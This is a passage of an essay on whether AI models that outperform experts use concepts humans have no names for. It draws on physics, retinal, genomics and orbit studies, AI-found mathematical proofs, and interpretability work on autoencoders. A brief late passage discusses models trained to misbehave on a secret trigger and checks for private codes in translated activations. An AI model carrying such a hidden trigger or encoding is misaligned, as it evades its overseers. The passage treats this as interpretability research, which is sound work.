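The two angles and two velocities describe the pendulum completely, so any other complete set of four variables must contain the same information in a different form. The program therefore need not have discovered new physics. Suppose a single pendulum has an angle of 20 degrees and a velocity of 30 degrees per second. A network could store their sum, 50, and the angle minus the velocity, −10. Half the sum of these two numbers is the angle, 20, and half their difference is the velocity, 30. A network can also mix variables in much more complicated ways.

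Chen and colleagues tested this by training a small network to calculate the familiar quantities from all four variables together. Its errors were about 10 degrees for each angle, and 88 and 127 degrees per second for the two velocities. With four variables from a standard linear method instead, the errors were 17 to 46 degrees and 164 to 380 degrees per second. The program's variables therefore held much of the familiar information, but either they had lost some detail or the small network couldn't extract all of it.

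Later work suggests that much of the strangeness came from the training method. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) found that the variables became much more orderly when training required them to change smoothly. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) used another revised method and obtained variables that closely resembled the ones physicists use. It also estimated the number of variables more accurately, at 4.02 for the double pendulum and 6.00 for an elastic pendulum that needs six. The original method gave 3.52 and 4.46 in the same comparison.

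The program also found eight variables in a video of a lava lamp and 24 in a video of flames. The researchers had no known set of variables to compare these with, so nobody can say whether they are familiar quantities in another form.

### A person's sex from a photograph of the retina

Eye doctors routinely photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The photographs show blood vessels, the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye), and the macula (which provides sharp central vision). Doctors can't tell from these photographs whether the patient is male or female.

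Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained a network that can tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina. It learned from the photographs of 284,335 patients and reached an AUC of 0.97 on two separate groups of people. This means that, given one man's photograph and one woman's, the network would rate the man's as more likely to be male 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This counts as superhuman competence, although eye doctors had never had a reason to practise the task.

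Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, pointed out that nobody had replicated the result. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, then reached an AUC of 0.93 with a new network. It was right 86.5% of the time on clear photographs and 77% of the time on photographs that specialists had rejected as too poor to assess, so it can't depend entirely on fine detail.

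The first attempts to explain the prediction used heat maps, which mark the parts of a photograph that most affect a network's answer. Poplin and colleagues made theirs with a smaller, weaker network than the one that scored 0.97, so the maps may not apply to the better network. The maps highlighted the optic disc in 78% of photographs and the blood vessels in 71%. Korot and colleagues found that their network's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 69.4% when disease affected the fovea, the centre of the macula. These results suggest that most of the main structures in the photograph contribute to the prediction, but they don't show whether the network responds to a structure's colour, shape or size.

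Takehiro Yamashita and colleagues directly measured known features of young adults' eyes and combined them to predict sex, with an AUC of 0.78. According to *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, women's retinas reflected more green and blue light than men's and had a more oval optic disc. But the team tested about 40 measurements without correcting for the chance that some would differ by luck. They also chose the measurements from medical knowledge, so the networks might use other features.

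In *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues trained a neural network on 4,746 retinal photographs and used heat maps and similar tools to list possible differences between the sexes. They tested the list on 100 new photographs, then retested the surviving differences on another 400. The second test confirmed five differences. Men had a darker area around the optic disc, more branches and more junctions in their blood vessels, a greater total vessel length, and greater vessel coverage in one quarter of the retina.

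All five differences are easy to state in familiar terms, but they are small. The largest was in the number of junctions, where the averages for men and women differed by 0.3 standard deviations. If the measurements follow bell curves, a difference of that size gives an AUC of only about 0.58. Combining all five would give about 0.65 if they were unrelated, but three of them describe much the same thing, the extent of the vessel network, so the real figure is probably lower.

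About 80 unrelated differences of 0.3 standard deviations each would give an AUC of 0.97. A network could therefore reach its score by adding up many weak clues, each of which a doctor could describe, much as weighted sums predict better than experts do. This would also explain why networks trained on more photographs do better. Networks trained on a few thousand photographs had AUCs between 0.60 and 0.75 in a comparison in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025). But a single subtle pattern that takes many examples to learn would produce the same trend.

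*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) altered retinal photographs to see what changed a network's prediction of sex. The network associated clearly visible vessels beneath the retina with men, the opposite of what earlier research had suggested. A panel of experts thought that the men and women in the dataset might have differed in short-sightedness or pigmentation. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026) still described the features behind the prediction as elusive.

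### Alzheimer's disease and the length of DNA fragments

Blood contains short fragments of DNA from dying cells. Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a network with seven billion weights, on such fragments and on DNA inside cells. The training data included methyl groups, chemical tags that help control which genes are active. Prima Mente then used Pleiades to build a classifier for Alzheimer's disease, with blood samples from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

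Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026, investigates how the classifier made its predictions. The researchers expected to find methylation, which earlier studies had linked to the disease. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of Pleiades and estimated how much each feature affected the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely tracked the length of the DNA fragments.

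Biologists can measure a DNA fragment's length by counting its letters, and cancer researchers already use fragment lengths to detect tumours. The new idea was to connect fragment length with Alzheimer's disease. Like Swanson's suggestion that fish oil might help with Raynaud's syndrome, it combined two things that already had names.

"Length" may still be only the closest familiar word for what the nine features represent. They responded to length in different ways, and Pleiades represented some lengths more precisely than others. One of the more precisely represented lengths was 167 letters, which biologists know as the length of DNA wrapped around one protein spool plus the short stretch that links it to the next. At least part of this finer pattern is therefore also familiar to biologists.

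The researchers next tried to diagnose the disease from fragment length alone. They calculated seven statistics, such as the average length and the share of very short fragments, for each of 354 regions of the genome. They kept 11 of these 2,478 candidates and combined them in a weighted formula. On 25 people from another study, the formula reached an AUC of 0.78, while similar formulas based on methylation or on the type of cell the DNA came from reached about 0.55. Combining all three kinds of information gave an AUC of 0.84.

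With so few people, these numbers are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for length runs from 0.56 to 0.95, and the one for methylation from 0.29 to 0.79. Goodfire also warns that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease. The formula shows that length is informative, but not how much of the original classifier's performance it reproduces. If the classifier also uses something unfamiliar, this test could have missed it.

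### Orbits without Newton's law

A model can also predict well without the concept people would expect it to need. For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the next positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999. Physicists can calculate the same orbits from known laws, so this performance isn't superhuman.

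Newton explained orbits by a force that depends on the masses of the sun and the planet and on the distance between them, *F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*². If the network had this concept, it should learn to predict the force from a limited number of examples. Vafa and colleagues gave it such examples and then had a program search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't include distance. When a simple method made the predictions from the planets' true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

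The search will return some formula even for predictions that follow no rule, so the odd formulas aren't evidence that the network had odd concepts. They show that the network didn't use Newton's concept of force when it would have helped, but they don't show what it used to predict orbits.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found a likely reason for the failure. The network had received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate labels, with nothing to indicate that label 3,000 was next to label 3,001. It had only partly learned their order, so it could not reliably calculate distances, which the force depends on.

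New networks were then trained on coordinates given as ordinary numbers. When a network could use the last 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit with an R² of 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. When it could use only the last two, the probes recovered the force with an R² of 0.999 and the ellipse's dimensions with about 0.9. The networks that used more positions also predicted more accurately. They seem to have fitted an ellipse to the planet's path and continued along it. Johannes Kepler had described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, so these networks had replaced Newton's concept of force with another human concept.

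Liu and colleagues didn't steer their networks to check whether the predictions depended on these quantities. Their networks also learned from simpler simulations, so the original network may have worked differently. In this case, they knew from the history of astronomy which quantities to probe for.

Vafa and colleagues found a better example of an unnamed concept in networks trained on Othello. When they trained such a network further to reconstruct the board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the same legal moves as the real one. In other tests, the networks tended to treat different boards alike when those boards allowed the same legal moves. Players have no term for such a group of boards, but "boards with the same legal moves" describes it exactly.

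### How far familiar terms reached

In each of the four investigations, familiar terms explained some of the findings but not all. Fragment length most closely matched individual features of a model. The pendulum variables made sense only as a group, and the ellipses appeared in networks that researchers had retrained for the purpose. The retinal differences explain the least, and they come from the only model of the four that clearly outperforms experts.

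How much work it took to identify a variable depended mostly on whether the researchers already had the right quantity on their list. Goodfire needed one study to get from nine unlabelled features to fragment length, because length is easy to measure and biologists had already named it. A second team had a plausible answer for the orbits within a year. Several groups have studied the retinal prediction since 2017 without fully explaining it.

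Researchers learned no new concept from any of the investigations. However, most investigations only compared a model's variables with quantities that people could already name or measure, so any new concept would be in the part that those quantities didn't explain. The results therefore count against the idea that an unnamed variable usually represents a concept humans lack, but they can't rule out new concepts in the retinal network.

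Researchers probably publish the cases they manage to explain and drop the rest, which would make familiar answers look more common than they are. The retinal studies are a partial exception, since researchers kept publishing incomplete and even contradictory results, perhaps because the original prediction was so surprising. A less striking model that nobody could explain might never have led to a paper.

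Researchers also have an incentive to report the opposite result, that the variables remain unidentified. Columbia Engineering announced the pendulum study under a headline about "alternative physics" and said that two of the variables "remain a mystery". The announcement left out a test in the paper that recovered angles and velocities from all four variables together. Selection could therefore distort the record in either direction, and four cases are far too few to show how often unnamed variables turn out to be familiar.

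A better estimate would need a list of models that beat experts, compiled before anyone had tried to explain them. For each model, researchers could report how much of its advantage over guessing they could reproduce with named quantities. On the retinal task, Yamashita's measurements would reproduce (0.78 − 0.5) / (0.97 − 0.5), or about 60%, of the network's advantage. This figure is rough because his measurements came from a small group of young adults, while the network's score came from much larger groups of mostly middle-aged patients.

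## Whether machine-made proofs contain new mathematical ideas

Open problems in mathematics are close to a list compiled in advance, because mathematicians wrote them down before any machine solved them. In 2023 the number theorist Thomas Bloom began a catalogue of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* counts 565 solved problems in it and 652 open ones. A Google DeepMind team tried its best system on 353 of the open problems, and the system solved nine.

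Mathematics also suits the question because a proof lays out its reasoning, so specialists can identify which of its ideas are old. AlphaGo's moves came with no explanation. However, a proof doesn't show how the model found it. A model could use an unfamiliar concept to decide which argument to try, then write the argument in familiar terms. A proof is therefore better evidence of which ideas are enough for a result than of which ideas the model used to find it.

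### Two problems from Erdős

A set of whole numbers is primitive if none of them divides another. The set {2, 5, 9, 21} is primitive, but adding 10 would change that because 2 and 5 both divide 10. Erdős problem 1196, from 1966, is about how large such sets can be. In April 2026 Liam Price, an amateur, solved it with ChatGPT.

*AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) describes a problem that ChatGPT solved. People who had tried it before began by rephrasing it in terms of probability, but ChatGPT kept the original terms. The mathematician Terence Tao says its solution still implies a link between whole numbers and probability. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford compared the solution to a chess opening that people had missed because of "human aesthetics and convention". A new opening consists of ordinary moves, so his comparison suggests that ChatGPT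 found a neglected combination of existing ideas more than a new concept.

In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a much more famous conjecture. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with a spacing of one unit, nearly every point has four neighbours at that distance, which makes about 2*n* pairs. If the spacing is one fifth of a unit, two points are one unit apart when they are five steps apart along a row or column, or three steps along one and four along the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². Nearly every point then has 12 neighbours at that distance, which makes about 6*n* pairs.

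As the grid gets finer, the number of pairs grows slightly faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed ε > 0, the number stays below *n*^(1+ε) once *n* is large enough. OpenAI's model found an infinite family of arrangements that exceed this limit for some fixed ε.

It used algebraic number theory, which studies number systems that extend the whole numbers. Nobody had successfully applied this field to the problem before. Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a top journal without hesitation. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) argues that an expert in algebraic number theory who looked for a counterexample would probably have found one. But most mathematicians believed the conjecture and tried to prove it, and experts in algebraic number theory had little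 reason to work on it. On this account, the discovery resembles Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome.

How people used the result is better evidence of something new. They improved on it within weeks, and four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques on another of Erdős's conjectures, that a set of numbers can't have both few sums and few products. For example, the numbers from 1 to 10 have only 19 different sums of two members but 42 different products, while the powers of two from 1 to 512 have 55 sums but only 19 products. The four found sets of real numbers for which both counts grow more slowly than the conjecture allows, though the version for whole numbers remains open.

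By the earlier test of reuse, a combination starts to work as a concept when it helps with a second problem. Here people applied it to the second problem themselves, so they could clearly learn it.

### A counterexample that explains little

The 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture was, in essence, that if a polynomial map changes volume by the same non-zero factor everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. A polynomial map takes several numbers and returns equally many, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, the map that turns (*x*, *y*) into (*x*, *y* + *x*²) leaves all areas unchanged, and subtracting *x*² undoes it.

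In July 2026 Anthropic's model Fable found a counterexample. A person can check it by calculating the factor and showing that two different inputs give the same output. The counterexample uses ordinary algebra, and the hard part was finding the right polynomials.

Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, describes how Tao worked through the example at length with GPT-5.6 to make it seem less miraculous. Tao judged it "highly unlikely" that brute force had found the example, so something in Fable must have guided the search towards the right polynomials. It could have been a concept that mathematicians lack or many weak clues, and researchers can't tell which from the polynomials alone. Tao's "digestion", as he called it, can't settle this either, because he may, like Nunn with the endgame tablebases, find a pattern in the answer that the machine never used. To find out,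 researchers would have to study Fable's activations while it searched.

In August, Schneier on Security sorted AI's mathematical results into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques, and found no substantial new conceptual framework among them. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that Astra, the model behind ten new results the company had just published, wasn't building new branches of mathematics.

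### From fluids to prime numbers

On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to a harder problem, the Navier–Stokes problem, which is one of seven Millennium problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. It proved that a fluid's speed can become infinite in a finite time when an outside force pushes the fluid. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge were working on a rival proof. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that their work built on a programme started by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. People had therefore identified at least one approach before any machine completed a proof. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a stronger result that needs no outside force.

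The next advance concerned prime numbers. The standard estimate for the number of primes below a million is about 78,628, which is 130 more than the true count of 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, implies that the error for primes up to *X* never grows much faster than √*X*, which is 1,000 when *X* is a million. The error depends on the zeros of the zeta function. Under the hypothesis, all of these zeros have real part ½, apart from some well-understood ones. A zero with real part 0.75 would allow errors on the scale of *X*^0.75, or about 31,600 for a million.

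The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the weaker claim that all the zeros lie to the left of some fixed line with real part below 1. OpenAI announced a proof on 6 October, with a 199-page paper that its model had written. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told the Hindustan Times that the proof used many things "people had toyed with". He added that people may have lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put those things together. His account matches the recombination view almost exactly, including its explanation of why people hadn't combined the ideas themselves.

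### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The release consisted of a four-page note and 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct and established the right statement. The code also proves the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the Riemann zeta function.

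The argument is based on a method that Sergei Stepanov used to prove a version of the hypothesis for equations over finite number systems. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 roots, counting repeats. For example, (*x* − 3)² has the root 3 twice. If every solution of an equation is a root of some nonzero polynomial of degree 100, repeated ten times, then the equation has at most ten solutions. More repeats at the same degree would give a lower limit.

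Mathematicians can detect a repeated root of a polynomial by differentiating it. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to differentiation, which made the method hard to use on primes. Alpöge combined two ideas in a simplified problem and then looked for a similar situation in number theory. This led him and Claude to the theta lift, a known construction that turns one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. They applied it repeatedly, so that each lift served the same purpose as one more repetition of a root.

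Claude proposed using about √*X* lifts for a sum over primes up to *X*, or a thousand in a row for primes up to a million. Alpöge says in the note that this would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and that Claude did tens of such things. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes the note at length. According to another Hindustan Times report, Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a problem he understood, and Claude then supplied key steps. Alpöge warned that his summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense".

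*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) lays out the argument in three stages. The first uses theta lifts and other tools from number theory to put an upper limit on certain weighted sums over primes. The limit holds throughout windows such as 10,000 to 1,000,000, and there are such windows arbitrarily far out. The second stage uses standard analysis to show that a zero to the right of Riemann's line would eventually make the sums exceed the limit. The third uses a known symmetry of the zeta function. A zero on the left with real part 0.3 would have a mirror image on the right with real part 0.7, so ruling out zeros on the right also rules them out on the left. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first stage.

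Keating's first impression was that the proof used "completely different ingredients" from OpenAI's, but the two may be more closely related. According to thezvi, Alpöge's timeline begins with a "Stepanov determinant" that OpenAI announced on 6 October, the same day as its proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

### How far mathematicians have got

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the proof, said that mathematicians knew it was correct but didn't know what it was. They have since made some progress in understanding it.

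*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide written with the help of three AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, a bound on sums over primes, and reduces that inequality to 13 statements in classical terms, none of which it fully proves.

Even so, the guide conveys the central idea, which Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes as a conflict between high divisibility and limited size. For example, a whole number divisible by 2²⁰ is either zero or at least 1,048,576 in size, so if it is also smaller than a million, it must be zero. Number theorists have long used arguments like this. Stepanov's argument is similar, with repeated roots in place of divisibility and the degree in place of size. The numbers in this proof come from elliptic curves and theta functions, which are also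 old subjects.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a 76,000-line proof of the same theorems, along with a more readable version of about 300,000 lines. Claude wrote all the code. Two other projects, also with a lot of help from AI, have produced accounts of 1,687 and 1,155 pages in ordinary mathematical language. No one has yet reviewed either account in full.

The newest explanation, Holtz's *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026), uses a sum over inert primes, which are primes that stay prime in a larger number system. For example, if we allow numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *i*² = −1, then 5 splits into (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*), but 3 doesn't split. Holtz gives a short derivation of the Riemann hypothesis from an average of this sum, taken only at the fourth powers (1, 16, 81 and so on), but she doesn't derive the limit on the sum. Mathematicians can therefore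 follow how the proof ends, but the hardest part, where any new idea would most likely be, still rests mainly on the Lean code.

### What Lean shows about expressibility

A small program called the kernel checks a Lean proof against fixed rules of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* calls this kind of software "hyper-literal". The kernel accepts no appeal to intuition, so every object in the proof needs an explicit definition built from earlier definitions, which lead back to the basic notions of Lean's logic.

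Everything in the proof can therefore be expressed, and the code fully describes any object Claude introduced that no mathematician had considered. This rules out one way the proof could have been alien, but it would be true of any Lean proof, whatever went on inside the model that wrote it. A concept that could not be defined might help a model choose its next step, but it could never appear in the code.

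An explicit definition can still be far too long to take in. Suppose a proof has a chain of 20 definitions, each after the first using the previous one twice. Written out in full, the last contains 2¹⁹ = 524,288 copies of the first. People cope with such chains by learning each definition as a unit, which they can do only if the definitions are well chosen.

Length alone is a poor guide to whether people can understand an idea. At ten seconds a line, the original code would take about 24 working years to read, while Sernau's short version, which proves the same theorems, would take about five weeks. A conclusion in November that the argument lay outside Michie's human window would have rested on a first draft. Alpöge said that the code was "full of garbage". According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he also admitted that he had been joking about a written version of more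 than 250,000 pages, a figure that several reports had repeated.

A person can read every line of a proof without understanding it. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, suggests that people feel they understand a theory when it is small enough to run in their heads, and even 76,000 lines are far too many for that. If the proof never gets much shorter, people may learn every definition in it without grasping why the whole thing works, like Edward's child who knows the rules of chess but can't follow the mate.

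### Whether the code contains concepts worth naming

Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that the original archive holds around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Counting these, or the definitions they use, as new concepts would be a mistake, because a programmer can define something merely to shorten the next line.

Much of the code isn't new mathematics either. A volunteer project described in ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the code. The rest builds the tools that argument needs, many of them established theories that nobody had yet added to Lean's library. That 6.6% is still more than a million lines, about 15 times the length of Sernau's entire proof.

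Sernau's method also shows that the original definitions mattered little. He expanded them into one long, flat proof, looked for steps to simplify, and condensed the result into definitions again. Some parts needed completely different arguments. If a proof can lose so much of its structure and still prove the same theorems, that structure was largely a product of how Claude wrote it.

Mathematicians studying the proof have named a few of its parts, including the "Stepanov determinant", prime "windows" and Rubinstein's "main inequality (M)". These are working labels that join familiar words or point to a formula specialists can read, so the parts are at most unnamed concepts that are now getting names. Mendel's idea went decades without the name "gene", so the lack of a celebrated new term after two weeks is hardly evidence that the proof contains nothing worth one.

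Reusing a method is better evidence of a new concept than naming it. According to Root.cz, the company Axiom Math extended the method on 29 November to the zeta functions of two large families of number systems, with a Lean proof that assumes three published theorems. The method therefore isn't limited to a single function, though these functions are closely related to Riemann's. Applying it to a distant problem, like the step from unit distances to sums and products, would be stronger evidence.

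### Old ideas on a large scale or new theory

In a March interview quoted by Understanding AI, Tao said mathematicians prized the Riemann hypothesis because they were fairly sure that a proof would need either "a new type of mathematics" or a connection between areas that nobody had linked. The second would be recombination, which fits the present evidence better.

Zador tried to measure how widely the proof ranges across mathematics. With Claude's help, he sorted the files of five Lean proofs into 35 fields. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis spanned the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields. Both figures were higher than those for the three human proofs in the comparison, which included Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Zador likens Claude's approach to Deep Blue's, since both depended on a search that no person could carry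 out.

The measurement is rough. Zador isn't a mathematician, and he sorted files automatically by the names in them. Unneeded material in the original code could also have made the proof look broader than it is. Still, few people could know a dozen fields well enough to combine them, so breadth alone might explain why nobody had found the proof.

The case for new theory rests mostly on the chain of theta lifts. Specialists already know theta lifts, Stepanov's method and sums over primes, but letting the number of lifts grow with the sum, so that the chain takes the place of repeated roots, is apparently new to them. Like AlphaGo's 37th move, this can be stated in one sentence, but that sentence doesn't explain why the chain works. Mathematicians may eventually find that the chain is one example of a general substitute for differentiation among whole numbers, which would clearly be a new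 and important concept. They may also find a shorter proof that needs no chain, as Alpöge seems to expect. He has said that the Riemann hypothesis "should be easy" and that any difficulty comes from how mathematicians currently set up the problem.

Specialists haven't yet agreed on whether the proof contains new mathematical ideas. James Maynard of Oxford said it was too early to tell how much of it was a deep conceptual breakthrough and how much used existing techniques. If a new concept does emerge, it may be hard to attribute. Claude suggested the length of the chain, but Alpöge had brought the problem to a point where the suggestion made sense. Mathematicians who rewrite the argument may also end up with an idea that neither Claude nor Alpöge had.

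### A proof without AI

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Maria Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released a draft of his own proof. The draft is about 940 pages long, and he worked on it for almost 12 years without using AI. In a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Brian Conrad of Stanford, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, calls the proof credible and without major gaps. He says its approach is completely different from Alpöge and Claude's.

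Masullo is more cautious. He said the paper was "in no way" fit for submission and that many imperfections still needed fixing. Mathematicians are working through it, and no one has checked it in Lean.

If Masullo's draft is correct, people could have proved the Riemann hypothesis without a machine's concepts. Claude's advantage on this problem would then have been mainly speed, since Alpöge's timeline covers less than six weeks. But a correct draft wouldn't show that familiar concepts were enough, because Masullo may have had to invent some of his own. It also wouldn't show that Claude's proof contains nothing new, because two proofs of the same theorem can depend on different ideas. If the draft fails, we would learn little, because one person's failure is no sign that others couldn't succeed.

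## Whether the unnamed part of a model grows with its ability

If training systems to outperform experts leads them to concepts that humans have no terms for, stronger systems should rely on such concepts more than weaker ones do. A single network or proof can't show whether this trend exists.

### A curve that rises and then falls

Chris Olah, a pioneer in studying the internals of neural networks, made a more detailed prediction, which Evan Hubinger (2019) describes in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. Olah draws a curve of how easy models are to understand as they get stronger. Very simple models, such as weighted sums, are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use rough substitutes instead. As models approach human performance, their concepts become crisp and familiar. Beyond human performance, the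 concepts stay crisp but become increasingly alien.

Olah's evidence for the rising part was that InceptionV1, an image network from 2014, has clearer concepts than AlexNet, from 2012. InceptionV1 sorts photographs into the same thousand categories more accurately, with only about a twelfth as many weights. "Capacity" must therefore mean something other than the number of weights, perhaps the number of layers, which rose from 8 to 22. But two networks that differ in many ways are weak evidence for a general rule.

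The falling part of the curve was a guess, though a plausible one, because a system may use up the distinctions people have already drawn and need others to improve further. But it could also improve by weighing familiar distinctions better. Olah said he could only speculate about where AlphaGo Zero would fall on the curve, but he thought it must have concepts that Go players lack. He hoped that people could understand them with effort, so the decline might begin with concepts that can still be taught. Hubinger suspects that the decline appears only because the curve describes an unaided human. He thinks understanding might keep rising or level off with AI help.

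The curve is hard to test on language models because their position on it depends on the task. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models are better than people at predicting the next word, the task the models were trained on. The same models were far below human level at most other tasks.

### What autoencoders leave out

Researchers can measure how much of the variance in a network's activations a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. These autoencoders had fewer than 300 features active on average and missed at most 35% of the variance.

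The part of a model that its features don't capture can matter more than its size suggests. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI ran GPT-4 on activations rebuilt from 16 million features, and its predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Olah as saying that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

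Some of this dark matter is only a limit of the autoencoder, since one with more features captures more of the model's activity. Some of it is harder to eliminate. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that larger autoencoders mostly do poorly on the same passages as smaller ones. Neither result shows whether the missing part contains unfamiliar concepts.

The captured part isn't fully understood either. According to *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, researchers who looked more closely at a feature they had labelled "God" found that it might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection to religion.

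Gao and colleagues also compared language models of different sizes. Larger models needed larger autoencoders to reach the same accuracy with the same number of features active at once. This could be because larger models have more concepts outside human vocabulary, or because they have stored more familiar facts.

### What survives translation into sentences

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to turn three Claude models' activations into English and back, which preserved 60% to 80% of the variance. Throughout training, this share was lower for Claude Opus 4.6 than for the smaller Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5, as the falling part of the curve predicts. But the two Haiku models had similar shares, although Haiku 4.5 is considerably more capable.

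The researchers warn against comparing these scores across model sizes, because they chose the training settings and budget separately for each model. The scores were also still rising with more training, so they partly reflect when the researchers stopped. On the open model Gemma-3-27B, for example, the share of variance recovered rose from 38% to 71% in a day and a half.

Each description is also limited to about 500 words and word fragments, however much the activations contain. If that leaves room for ten equally important facts, a description could capture 71% of the facts when a small model's activations contain 14, but only 50% when a larger model's contain 20. The share would fall even if plain English could express every fact.

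The Opus descriptions were the most informative on four of the five tests where the researchers knew what information to expect. So a lower share of recovered variance doesn't mean that a model's activations are harder to put into words.

A high share could also mislead if the descriptions carried information in a private code. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. These changes lowered the scores only slightly, so most of the recovered information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

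They also discuss information that a model might be unable to put into words. If someone trains a model to misbehave when it sees a secret trigger, the model may be unable to report the trigger even when other methods can detect it. But the trigger might be an ordinary phrase, so a model's inability to describe something doesn't prove that people lack a term for it.

### What can influence a model's own words

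*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Wes Gurnee and colleagues, measures how much of a model's activity the model can readily report. It uses the Jacobian lens, which gives each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary a direction in the activations. To find these directions, the researchers calculate how a tiny change in the activations would affect the chance of producing each one, either immediately or later in the text, and average the results over a thousand prompts. The J-space is the set of activations that can be built by adding up a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

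In the researchers' tests, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in a layer's activations. The researchers also recorded the activation patterns for ordinary named concepts, and typically only 6–7% of the variance in each pattern lay in the J-space. Most of what the model stores about a familiar concept is therefore outside the J-space, so what lies outside it doesn't necessarily lack a human name.

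The small part of the model's activations inside the J-space has most of the influence on what the model reports. In one experiment, researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They altered the activations to replace its choice with another, such as soccer with rugby. The new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they replaced only the J-space part, compared with 5% when they replaced only the rest, scaled to the same strength.

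A model can also use a familiar concept without its name entering the J-space. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to continue a passage that called for an adjective, it produced one, but "adjective" did not appear in the J-space. The word did appear when they asked what part of speech would come next. Anthropic also reports that when researchers blocked Claude's J-space, it could still speak fluently and recall simple facts but lost more complex abilities.

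Pierucci and colleagues see the J-space as a way to ask how much of a model's organisation has direct verbal access, which is a different question from how much of it people could describe. The one trend across model sizes also points away from models becoming more alien as they grow. When the researchers told models to think about a concept while copying unrelated text, the concept tended to appear in the J-space more often in larger models. But this measures control over familiar concepts, so it provides little evidence about unfamiliar ones.

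### Whether a neuron with one job has a name

Many researchers turned to autoencoders because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are much simpler than that. In the essay, which the newsletter post *I Can See Everything* quotes at length, he treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two "poles". He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% aren't yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights.

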